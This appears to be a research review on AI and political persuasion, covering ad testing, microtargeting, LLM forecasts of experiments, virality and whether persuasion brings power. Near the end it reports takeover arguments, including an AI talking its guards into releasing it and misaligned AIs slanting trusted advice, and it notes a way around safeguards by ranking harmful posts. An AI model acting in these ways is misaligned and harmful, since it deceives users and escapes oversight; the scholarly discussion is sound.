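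Control over what a model will argue could matter more than the model's quality. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of leading models in August 2025, the chatbots agreed to argue the side they were given in 100 per cent of conversations. The researchers asked them to argue only for immigration and against the minimum wage, so the study did not test whether they would argue the opposite sides as readily. A developer could train its model to refuse one side's requests, and a government could order the developer to do so. If the strongest models all refused the same side, that side would have to rely on weaker models or on people, while its opponents could still use the strongest models. Refusing both sides would avoid this imbalance, but it would favour whoever already has the larger audience.

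The developer of a popular chatbot also has a ready audience, which campaigns lack. If a chatbot reached 40 per cent of voters and a slant in its answers moved them by one point, the average shift across all voters would be 0.4 points, four times the advantage of the campaign that used AI in its texts. The one-point effect is an assumption, because nobody has measured the effect of such a slant over months of use. Fox News is the nearest precedent for an audience that returns every day, but a chatbot answers each user separately, so outsiders would find a slant harder to detect than on a broadcast that everyone can watch.

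Competition would limit a chatbot's influence if people used several with different slants, just as having more cable channels seems to have reduced the effect of Fox News. It would do little if one owner or government controlled most of the chatbots, or if people stayed with one, as most Fox viewers did when they were no longer paid to watch another channel.

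## Predicting which message will persuade and how far it will spread

A persuader who controls a channel has to choose a message, and one who doesn't also needs people to share it. Political professionals are poor at guessing which message will persuade, though testing can partly make up for this. How widely people will share a message depends much more on chance.

### Professionals' forecasts

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested the intuitions of people who work in politics. They collected 172 short texts that campaigners had used to argue for or against 21 policies, such as legalising marijuana, cancelling student debt and tightening border security. The texts came from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One text cited a Gallup poll in which 66 per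 cent of Americans supported legal marijuana.

In a survey experiment, 23,167 people read messages about three of the issues or read none, then gave their opinions. Broockman and colleagues estimated each message's effect from the resulting 67,215 answers. They then asked 1,524 practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, and 21,247 members of the public, to predict the effects. According to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, 65 per cent of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91 per cent had helped to develop messages. However, 72 per cent were Democrats, so the results are weaker evidence about Republican consultants.

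Practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance. The public overestimated how easy other people are to persuade, and once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Long experience and expertise in an issue made no difference either.

Some of the practitioners' errors may reflect noise in the experiment. Even without a control group, the 67,215 answers would average only about 390 per message. If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30, Lehr's rule implies that a comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more. A forecaster who knew every message's true effect would therefore often have seemed wrong. The noise may have hidden some skill in both groups, but it gave the public no advantage over the professionals.

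Expertise did help in a smaller study of messages encouraging mask-wearing during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages on Republicans and Democrats. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts were correlated with the real effects, but all three groups overestimated how well the messages would work. Professionals may have a more realistic idea of how small effects usually are but not know which message will work best. That would explain why they lost their advantage when Broockman and colleagues corrected for the public's inflated expectations.

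### How much campaign ads differ

Predicting poorly which message will persuade does a campaign little harm if all its messages work about equally well. The best evidence on how much they differ is the archive of 617 ads that Hewitt and colleagues obtained from the testing company Swayable. It covers 146 survey experiments, with over 500,000 participants, that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns commissioned in 2018 and 2020. Participants watched either a campaign ad or a public service video on a subject such as texting while driving, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. They received every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns could not withhold unfavorable results.

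| Elections | Average effect (points out of 100) | Spread of true effects | Range covering about 95% of ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.4 | −0.5 to 5.1 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 1.5 |

The spread of true effects is their standard deviation across ads, and the last column assumes that they follow a bell curve. The original article gave the 2018 spread as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.

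The differences between ads are small in absolute terms but large compared with the average effect. Ads that are 50% more or 50% less persuasive than average are common. Based on the 2018 figures, a few ads probably lost votes for the candidates who paid for them.

The average effect in races below the presidency roughly halved between 2018 and 2020, so a campaign that relied on the 2018 average in 2020 would have expected too large an effect. Some of the drop may come from differences between the experiments. The 2018 archive included more primaries, and its questionnaires sometimes let people answer "no opinion". Participants who had not seen a campaign ad chose that answer more often, which could have shifted the estimated average but should not have affected the differences between ads.

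### Separating real differences from luck

Swayable showed each ad to a few hundred people, about 350 to 720 on average, depending on the election. With groups that small, two equally good ads will often get quite different results. Hewitt and colleagues used a random-effects meta-analysis to estimate how much of the variation between results was real. Because sampling error is independent of an ad's true effect, the two variances add up:

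variance of the results = variance of true effects + variance from sampling error

Researchers can estimate the variance of the true effects by subtracting the variance due to sampling error, which they calculate from the number of people in each group, from the variance of the observed results. Suppose the results of a set of ads have a standard deviation of 1.58 points and each result has a standard error of 1.5. The variance of the true effects is then 1.58² − 1.5², or about 0.25, so their standard deviation is about 0.5 points, and sampling error accounts for about 90% of the variance in the results.

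When Hewitt and colleagues simulated data in which every ad had the same true effect, their method wrongly detected differences about 5 per cent of the time, the expected rate. In the real data, differences between ads were clear in 2018 and in the 2020 presidential race, but less certain in the other 2020 races, where the confidence interval for the spread in ad effects runs from 0 to 0.85.

Campaigns choose among their own ads, so the variation in ads' effects within a single experiment matters most to them. That variation was 1.3 points in 2018, 0.4 points in the down-ballot races of 2020 (not statistically distinguishable from zero) and 0.3 points in the 2020 presidential race.

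The same arithmetic shows how far to trust an ad that does well in a test. The best guess of its true effect is somewhere between its own result and the average for all ads:

best guess = average + [variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance from sampling error)] × (result − average)

In the example, the fraction is 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.25), or one tenth. An ad that tests 3 points above average is therefore probably about 0.3 points better than average. Cutting the standard error to 0.5 would raise the fraction to a half but would take nine times as many participants.

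### Features that stopped working

If certain features reliably made ads persuasive, campaigns could choose effective ads without testing them. Hewitt and colleagues collected theories from academic research and from notes Swayable's staff took in meetings with campaigners. The theories concerned features such as negative or positive tone, anger and enthusiasm, new facts about the candidate, testimonials, production quality and who delivers the message. At least two research assistants rated each ad on these features, and the researchers checked whether the ratings predicted the ads' effects.

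In 38 of 39 comparisons, the relationship changed direction or lost statistical significance from one set of elections to another. The exception was "pushiness", meaning how forcefully an ad told viewers what to think or do, but one consistent result in 39 could easily be chance. Pushier ads improved the candidate's favourability rating in both sets of 2020 races, but did not consistently affect votes. Raters also often disagreed about how pushy an ad was. The reliability of a single rater was 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with over 0.8 for the messenger's race or gender.

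The main features together explained between 0 and 39 per cent of the variation in the ads' effects on votes, depending on the election. The features that mattered in one election did not matter in the next, which limits their usefulness for prediction. These comparisons are also only descriptive, because campaigns choose their ads' features, and an ad with testimonials may differ from others in many ways that nobody rated.

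The kind of ad that persuades voters may change, because they judge an ad against everything else they have heard. For example, an ad about a candidate's experience may work better after an opponent has attacked it. Results for AI persuaders have also varied. Instructing them to rely on information worked well in one set of experiments but made no difference on average in another. It is easier to predict what will increase turnout, because research on getting supporters to vote has found methods that work across many experiments.

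Similar problems arise outside politics. Hewitt and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,964 experiments on website design, in which the effects averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.043 standard units. They also cite a study of 22 messages encouraging flu vaccination. All 22 raised vaccination rates, by 1 to 3 percentage points, but it was hard to predict which would work best.

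### Testing instead of guessing

A campaign that can test its ads before buying airtime does not need to predict which ones will persuade. The firm Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 most competitive races for the House of Representatives before the 2018 election and in 20 of 36 before the 2022 election. Other firms sell the same service, so the share of races with tested ads was probably higher.

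Suppose a campaign makes ten ads whose true effects average 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of the ten is typically about 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.77 points, above average. If the campaign tests the ads with a standard error of 1.5 points and airs the winner, it can expect to gain only 0.24 points over an average ad, because the winner often scores highest by chance. With a standard error of 0.5, the expected gain is 0.54 points, which is 45 per cent more persuasion for the same airtime.

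Hewitt and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much a typical Senate campaign should spend on testing ads. They assumed that making an ad costs $15,000, each test participant costs $2.50, and $200 of ordinary advertising gains one net vote. For each budget, they ran 10,000 simulated experiments with different numbers of ads and participants, spent the remaining money airing the winning ad, and looked for the combination that gained the most votes. The campaign should spend 10 to 13 per cent of its media budget on testing if ads' effects varied as much as they estimated, with a spread about half the average effect, but nothing if the effects barely varied.

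| Media budget | Net votes without testing | Extra votes from testing | Cost per vote with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | $152 |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | $124 |

A campaign with five times as much money as its rival gains five times as many votes if neither tests its ads, and about six times as many if both do. The richer campaign's benefit from testing alone is nearly ten times as large as the poorer one's. A test costs the same however often the winning ad runs, so a campaign that buys more airtime gets more from each result. It can also afford to make more ads and test them on more people. Hewitt and colleagues therefore conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections.

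These gains depend on ads' effects varying by about as much as the simulations assume. In the 2020 races, the spread in effects on votes was closer to 40 per cent of the average effect than to half, which would make testing less valuable. The simulations also leave out the opponent. If both sides test equally well, much of the advantage cancels out, although a rich campaign would still benefit more than a poor one.

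### What a test cannot tell

A survey test ranks ads by their effect on attentive viewers a few minutes after viewing, but a campaign needs to know which ad will win the most votes on election day. The ranking carries over if the ratio of field effect to survey effect is the same for every ad, but no test has established that it is. Hewitt and colleagues cite two reassuring studies. In one, the messages that persuaded best in surveys also tended to have the largest effects on behaviour. In the other, laboratory and field results corresponded closely.

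The ranking of ads could also change if their effects fade at different rates. Suppose one ad moves viewers by 3 points and keeps 10 per cent of its effect until polling day, while another moves them by 2 points and keeps 30 per cent. The first ad would rank higher in the survey, but by polling day its effect would be 0.3 points and the second ad's would be 0.6. Hewitt and colleagues found little evidence on whether some ads' effects last longer than others', so nobody knows how often such reversals happen.

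A result can also go out of date during a campaign, for instance if the opponent changes strategy or a scandal breaks. But when Coppock and colleagues tested seven presidential ads at several points in the 2016 race, they found similar effects each time. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments that tested the same policy ads twice, six months apart, and the ads that did better in the first test tended to do better in the second. However, lessons about which kinds of ad work often did not carry over from 2018 to 2020. Campaigns can therefore trust a test of a particular ad more than a general rule they infer from it.

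Finally, a test can only compare existing ads, so it will not reveal a campaign's most persuasive argument if the campaign has not thought of it.

### Matching messages to people

Targeting, which means sending each person the argument most likely to suit them, offers another way to improve on the average message.

The best-known evidence comes from commercial advertising. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three field experiments that reached over 3.5 million people. They inferred personality from Facebook activity, such as page likes, and showed people ads written for extraverts or introverts, or for people more or less open to new experiences. Ads that matched the audience's personality drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than ads that did not.

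These percentages are relative to a very low base. If one person in 10,000 buys after seeing an ordinary ad, a 50 per cent increase means one more buyer for every 20,000 people. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson also disputed the causal claim in 2018, because Facebook's system chooses which users see each ad, partly by predicting who will respond. The people who saw the matched and mismatched ads may therefore have differed in ways the researchers did not control, and some of the apparent effect of matching may come from Facebook's choices. Purchases are also easier to influence than political opinions.

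Ben Tappin and colleagues tested targeted political ads in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). They showed many ads about a policy to a large sample, used the results to train a machine-learning model to predict which ad would work best for which kind of person, and tried the model's choices on new participants. When all the ads concerned the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70 per cent more persuasive than the other strategies they tried.

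The advantage of targeting appeared mainly on one of the two policies studied, and it was smaller when the model had to choose which issue to raise with each person. Using more than one personal characteristic brought no further gain. Targeting may therefore need little personal data, but it does need many tested ads, so it probably favours rich campaigns, as testing does.

Language models could remove the need to produce many ads, because they can write a new message for each person. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). They gave GPT-4 information that 8,587 participants had provided about themselves, and it wrote messages for them on four political issues. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that chance could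 explain. In the larger conversation experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, personalisation did increase persuasion, but by less than half a percentage point on average.

Tappin and colleagues learned from test results which ads worked for whom, while GPT-4 had to predict from a person's description which argument would appeal to them. Its predictions may have been no better than those of the political professionals. Tailored messages could become more effective if models learned from large-scale experiments.

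### Forecasts by language models

Language models could also save campaigns money by predicting the results of tests. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4's predictions on 70 survey experiments with national samples of Americans, covering 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. The researchers described hypothetical participants to GPT-4, showed it the material from each experiment and asked how those people would respond. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The model was also accurate on unpublished studies, so it was not merely repeating published results.

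An updated version of the study appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. As the economist Steve Bickley explains in a commentary, the model predicted effects about twice as large as the true ones. Its forecasts still often distinguished more effective treatments from less effective ones, and combining them with people's forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. A persuader choosing between messages needs to know how they rank more than how large their effects are, and can correct a consistent twofold exaggeration by halving every forecast.

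Yet a correlation across 70 experiments on different subjects may overstate how well a model can rank similar messages. The model could do well by predicting that some kinds of treatment are stronger than others, or that opinions on some subjects are easier to change. The study's closest test of ranking similar messages used social media posts that might reduce people's intention to get a Covid-19 vaccine. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone pick the most harmful ones from a set. Safeguards could miss this, because a developer that blocks requests for propaganda may not block requests to compare existing examples.

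GPT-4 was much less accurate when the researchers asked it to predict 15 large studies that included field experiments, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found a similar weakness in predictions of behaviour. They had three small models simulate 59,508 participants in an experiment that tested 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change in 62 countries. The models predicted individual people's answers almost as accurately as simple regressions fitted to the same outcomes. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by an average of about 9 points out of 100, roughly twice the regressions' error.

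The errors were larger for environmental action than for beliefs or policy support. In the real data, people's beliefs about climate change correlated only weakly with their actions (0.11). In the simulated data the correlation was 0.39 or higher, so the models seem to have predicted actions as if people act on their opinions. When Li and Ji reversed the argument of an intervention, the models' estimates of its effect on beliefs generally fell, but their estimates for action followed no consistent pattern.

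Giving the models examples of similar participants made the simulated answers more realistic but worsened the effect estimates in 8 of 9 cases. A campaign that chooses a simulation because its voters resemble real ones could therefore choose the wrong one for comparing messages. In a separate experiment on how people judge accuracy, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not reliably reproduce their size.

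The models in Li and Ji's study were cheap and already dated. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested some of the most capable models on experiments whose results became public only after the models' training data ended. She gave them the researchers' published plans and asked for forecasts. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect of the other papers. Newer models generally did better than older ones, and the ranges they gave around their forecasts were about the right width.

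An error of 0.053 standard deviations is impressive for economics but large for campaign ads. In an evenly split race, it equals about 2.7 points of vote share. In the Swayable archive, the spread of true effects was between 0.3 and 1.4 points. If Astra's errors were as large for ads and differed from ad to ad, it could rarely identify the best one. The comparison may be too harsh, because some of the measured error comes from noise in the economists' results, and an error that affected every ad equally would not change the ranking. Vivalt's experiments also did not involve choosing among similar messages.

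Models may be most useful for discarding the weakest drafts before a campaign tests the rest on people. This would help poorer campaigns most, since they cannot afford many tests. But if a model is trained mainly on survey data, its forecasts will have the same limits as survey tests, including uncertainty about which effects will last.

### Why the same song succeeds and fails

Forecasting a message's total effect also requires predicting how many people it will reach. Persuaders know roughly how many views they will get when they buy advertising, but not when they rely on people to share the message.

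Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported the Music Lab experiment in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download those they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

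Because the songs were identical and the participants were randomly assigned, any large difference between worlds had to come from chance and from people copying one another. The choices of participants who could not see the download counts gave a measure of each song's quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the rest varied greatly. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

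Seeing other people's choices also made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. This inequality and the unpredictability both increased when the researchers ranked the songs by downloads, which made other visitors' choices more prominent. A few early downloads, perhaps by chance, could move a song up the list, where more people would try it. Social media feeds that promote popular posts work in a similar way.

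The Music Lab participants had no earlier opinion of the songs and could download them for free. Political messages reach audiences who already favour one side, which probably makes their spread more predictable. But the experiment shows that even perfect knowledge of a message's quality may not be enough to predict its success.

### A ceiling on prediction

A forecast of how widely something will spread can fail because the forecaster lacks information or because the outcome is partly random. Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016). Their reasoning starts from a division of the variance in success:

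variance in success = variance that differences between messages explain + variance among identical messages

Better data can reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about the first part of the sum but not about the second. No forecast could therefore explain a larger share of the variation than the first part makes up. In the Music Lab, researchers could observe the second part directly by comparing the eight worlds, but outside the laboratory each message spreads only once, so researchers can't make that comparison.

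Martin and colleagues tried to predict the size of Twitter cascades, the chains of reposts that follow an original post. They had unusually extensive data on the users, the content and the success of earlier posts, but their best models explained less than half of the variation in cascade size. Most of the predictive power came from the success of a user's earlier posts.

The model explained less than half of the variation, perhaps only because it was a poor model. To see how accurate a perfect model could be, the researchers simulated posts spreading through a network like Twitter's. Prediction could be very accurate, but only if all the posts were of similar quality and the forecaster knew that quality exactly. Small errors in judging quality, or slight differences between posts, sharply lowered the best possible accuracy. The researchers concluded that the realistic limit is probably close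 to the accuracy they had achieved. This conclusion, unlike the result from the real data, depends on how well the simulation represents the way people share posts.

It is easier to predict how far a message will spread once it has started spreading. In *Can Cascades Be Predicted?* (2014), Justin Cheng and colleagues looked at photos on Facebook that users had already reshared five times and predicted which would reach ten. Their predictions were correct about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A persuader can therefore post many messages and pay to promote those that catch on, just as a campaign tests many ads and airs the one that tests best.

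A persuader can also try to fake early popularity. In a later version of the Music Lab, Salganik and Watts reversed the download rankings, making the least popular songs appear the most popular. Many songs then became popular because people believed they already were. But the best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall. False signals, such as those from automated accounts that repost a message, may therefore help an average message more than they harm an excellent one.

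### Predictable averages and unpredictable outcomes

The average effect of many ads can be easy to predict even when the effect of each ad is not. Based on the range in the Swayable archive, a campaign that airs a new presidential ad can reasonably expect a survey effect between 0.2 and 1.5 points, even if it has no idea where in that range the ad will fall. If it airs 20 different ads equally often, their average effect will probably be close to 0.8 points, because the stronger and weaker ads will largely cancel out.

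Averages are less dependable for shared messages because a few messages account for most of the audience. Suppose one post in 1,000 reaches a million people and each of the others reaches 100. A persuader who publishes 1,000 posts can expect a total audience of about 1.1 million. But the chance that none of them reaches a million people is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, in which case the total audience is only 100,000. The forecast becomes usable with 10,000 posts, when the persuader can expect ten of them to reach a million people each and a total audience of about 11 million, with a standard deviation of about 3 million.

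AI makes it cheap to write 10,000 posts. The success of any one post is hard to predict, but the average across all of them could be fairly steady, though only if they succeed or fail independently. If they all come from the same accounts and make the same argument, a platform may remove them together, or the public may tire of them all at once. The posts would also compete with one another, and with everyone else's, for people's limited attention.

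Publishing more posts also does not help a persuader who needs one particular message to reach most of the public by a fixed date. Such a persuader is safer paying for views or controlling the channel than relying on sharing. This makes the number of views predictable, but their effect on opinion remains as uncertain as before.

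## Judging whether changed opinions would amount to power

Persuasion brings power only if enough people act on their changed opinions in time to affect who makes the decisions. The AI texting campaigns of the 2026 American midterms are a good example because figures exist for almost every step between a message and a vote.

### From 3 million texts to a few hundred votes

Vector Political's 3 million texts led to about 35,000 conversations, by the firm's own count. For the effect of each conversation, a convenient figure comes from David Rand, a senior author of Lin and colleagues' study of AI and voters. He told the news agency AFP, in a report that Vanguard carried, that about one in 25 American participants switched their intended vote. At that rate,

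35,000 / 25 = 1,400

people switched at first. If a third of the effect lasts for a month, about 470 of them are left, or one for every 6,400 texts.

The one-in-25 figure is too generous. Lin and colleagues estimate in their article's supplement that talking to the pro-Harris AI raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by 2.13 percentage points, and talking to the pro-Trump AI raised Trump's share by 1.41. These are net gains. Counting everyone who changed their answer would give a higher number, because some people move away from the candidate, but only the net gain helps to win an election. At these net rates, the 35,000 conversations produced between about 490 and 750 extra votes at first. The midpoint, 1.77 votes per 100 conversations, gives 620 extra votes at first and about 210 after a month, or one for every 14,500 texts.

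The table changes one input at a time.

| What changes | Assumption | Extra votes left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35,000 conversations, 1.77 votes per 100, a third retained | 210 |
| Weaker persuasion | 0.57 votes per 100, the low end of the interval for Trump | 70 |
| Stronger persuasion | 7.2 votes per 100, the gain for Canada's Conservative leader | 840 |
| More fading | 14 per cent retained, as with policy opinions after ten months | 90 |
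| No fading | Every conversation takes place just before the vote | 620 |
| Fewer replies | One in 113, as with Chen and colleagues' invitation | 160 |
| More replies | 1.7 per cent, as in Ace Parsi's campaign | 300 |
| A different audience | 21 million people who already consult chatbots about the election | 124,000 |

Perfect timing could at most triple the estimate, by preserving the whole effect. Better persuasion might quadruple it if voters know as little about the candidates as Canadians apparently did. The campaign would gain about 20 votes if replies, persuasion and retention all took their worst values in the table, and about 3,700 if all three took their best, which is roughly one vote for every 800 texts.

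Reach has much more room to grow, because about 99 in 100 texts led to no conversation. The last row uses an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in *دراسة أميركية*, an Asharq Al-Awsat article on AI and the midterms. In that survey, 8 per cent of American adults said they had used chatbots for information about the elections. That is about 21 million people, or 600 times as many as talked to Vector's system. No campaign can reach that many people by text, so the row describes what a company that controls a chatbot's answers might achieve. It also assumes that the chatbot argues openly for one candidate with every user, as the AI did in the experiments, and many users would object to that. A slant too mild to notice would be worth about 12,000 votes spread across the country if it had a tenth of the effect.

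### What the estimate leaves out

The people who replied to the texts were not a random sample of voters. If most already supported the candidate, the campaign had few votes to win among them. Lin and colleagues found no difference between Harris and Trump supporters in how much the AI changed their intended votes, which is mildly reassuring, but that comparison is imprecise, and their participants were paid and had agreed in advance to talk to an AI. The estimate of the campaign's effect also assumes that every conversation was an attempt to persuade, but CBS News describes campaigns that used the systems partly to find out what voters cared about.

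Opponents could cancel the gain, if a rival firm sent as many texts with an equally good system.

Repeated contact might make the estimate too low. Each participant in the voting experiment had a single conversation, but a campaign or chatbot could hold many with the same person. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports experiments with imitations of a search engine, Twitter and a voice assistant, in which repeated exposure to similarly biased content could produce growing shifts in opinions and voting preferences. These were simulations, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues still list the effect of repeated AI conversations as an open question. Effects that add up in a laboratory session may add up less over months in which people also hear from other sources.

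Finally, the estimate counts intentions. Rand himself cautioned that a voting intention isn't a vote.

### From opinion to action

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can get people to act rather than just agree. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some participants talked to an AI about one of several real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The AI was instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group talked to an AI about an unrelated topic, such as recycling. Participants in both groups could then open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and sign. The researchers counted as signers only those who completed every step.

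The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes, raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants who had talked to the AI also gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could move the money to another charity. The effect on effort was weaker. When participants could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money, those who had talked to the AI made about 2.3 more clicks, but this difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

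The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Telling the AI to concentrate on information about the issue roughly tripled its effect on opinions in the first experiment but made no difference to signing. In the second, the same instruction raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose freely among all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

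Those two correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With only 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider. Signing rates also varied little between strategies, so there was little variation for opinions to predict. The finding about information is more secure, since the researchers assigned the instructions at random to large groups and got the same pattern twice. It means the best method for changing minds, which most of the earlier AI experiments relied on, may be a poor way to get people to act.

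The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. Lin and colleagues found a similar split among voters. The AI changed candidate preferences mostly among the opposing candidate's supporters, but it raised the stated likelihood of voting among supporters of the candidate it promoted, by a little over 2 points out of 100. Nearly all of that increase came from people who had not been certain to vote. In earlier field experiments, visits from human canvassers likewise raised turnout far more reliably than they changed votes.

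Someone who wants power may therefore need to change opinions much less than the debate about persuasion assumes. Supporters who would otherwise stay at home are an easier target than opponents, and AI texting systems are well suited to finding them. The firm Convos sells a system that rates each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign) and passes the score on. But signing a petition takes a minute and requires no sacrifice, and the people who signed were in a paid study. Neither experiment shows whether an AI could get the same people to join a strike, break a law or vote against their party.

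### Opinions that people hide

In a dictatorship, the gap between opinion and action can be much wider, because people have reasons to hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls hiding one's views in this way preference falsification, and developed the idea in an article on the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 and in the book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, people weigh their private dislike of the government against the danger of showing it, and the danger shrinks as more people protest. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins in.

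Suppose ten people will each join a protest once a certain number of others have joined, and their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with a threshold of 0 protests, but nobody else will join a crowd of one. Now suppose one of the people with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly angrier and will join just one other person. The crowd grows to two, so the person who needed two joins, then the person who needed three, and so on until all ten are protesting. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5.

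Even a poll in which everyone answered honestly about the government could not have predicted this, because it depended on the order of the thresholds, not on the average opinion. Kuran used this argument to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everybody. In a survey a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them.

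His account makes it hard to infer power from average effects, whether large or small. A message that changed almost nobody's opinion might still bring down a government if it reached the one person whose threshold mattered, or made people think that others were about to protest. Years of propaganda might leave people repeating the official line without believing any of it. The rulers could not tell whether their propaganda had worked, because their subjects would have the same reasons to lie to them as to anyone else.

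The theory's weakness is that nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand. Almost any outcome fits some set of thresholds, including a regime that lasts for decades and one that collapses in a week, so the theory is better at explaining surprises than at forecasting them. For the same reason, someone who wanted to start such a chain reaction wouldn't know whom to persuade.

### Why some expect persuasion to bring power

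In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included social manipulation in a short list of abilities that could give an advanced AI a decisive advantage. Such an AI could recruit human helpers, talk its guards into releasing it, or persuade governments to follow policies that suited it, all without having to win over the public.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to very strange outcomes. His prediction about persuasion has held up reasonably well in text conversations with strangers, where AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in the experiments of 2025 and 2026, but there is less evidence of the strange outcomes.

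Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) is more cautious than its subtitle, which mentions an AI takeover. He expected persuasive technology to improve slowly and defences to improve with it, leaving society only somewhat worse at reasoning together. He worried that even this decline would make society worse at noticing and solving problems, including the dangers of AI itself. He also thought that people would use the tools on themselves and their own side. An ideological movement might gain few converts that way, but its members would become more committed and harder to persuade.

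In 2021 the AI researcher Beth Barnes, who later founded the evaluation organisation METR, wrote that she doubted a short conversation with an untrusted stranger could change anyone's important decisions, partly because evolution should have left humans with some resistance to such persuasion. She was more worried about long relationships. She thought friends and partners probably influence people much more than advertisements do because they spend years with them. An AI companion or assistant that people talked to every day might gain a similar influence, with a company or government deciding what the AI believed. In the worst case, she thought, this could lead to stable authoritarian rule or to groups too isolated to cooperate. Even so, she guessed that the threat was about a tenth as large as the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals.

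A more recent post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, takes this argument further. According to the post, a persuasive AI will resemble an adviser whose advice is nearly always worth taking, rather than the salesman people tend to imagine, whose motives they would suspect. Trusting the AI will therefore be in the user's interest, and the danger lies in the rare occasions when its advice is slanted and the user has no reason to check.

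Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if everyone can buy equally persuasive systems, power could go to the companies that supply them, which decide what their models will argue for. The researchers also point out that cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals, and that an AI that persuades by giving information could leave people better informed if the information is accurate.

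### Why others doubt it

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most writers on propaganda suppose. They check what they hear against what they already believe, and consider who is telling them and why. He reads the evidence as showing that mass persuasion mostly succeeds when it tells people what they were already inclined to accept. In his view, false beliefs often spread because they do their holders little harm and rarely affect what anyone does.

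Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, have applied a similar argument to AI. They argue that misleading content was never scarce, so making more of it changes little when people's attention is limited and most ignore it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

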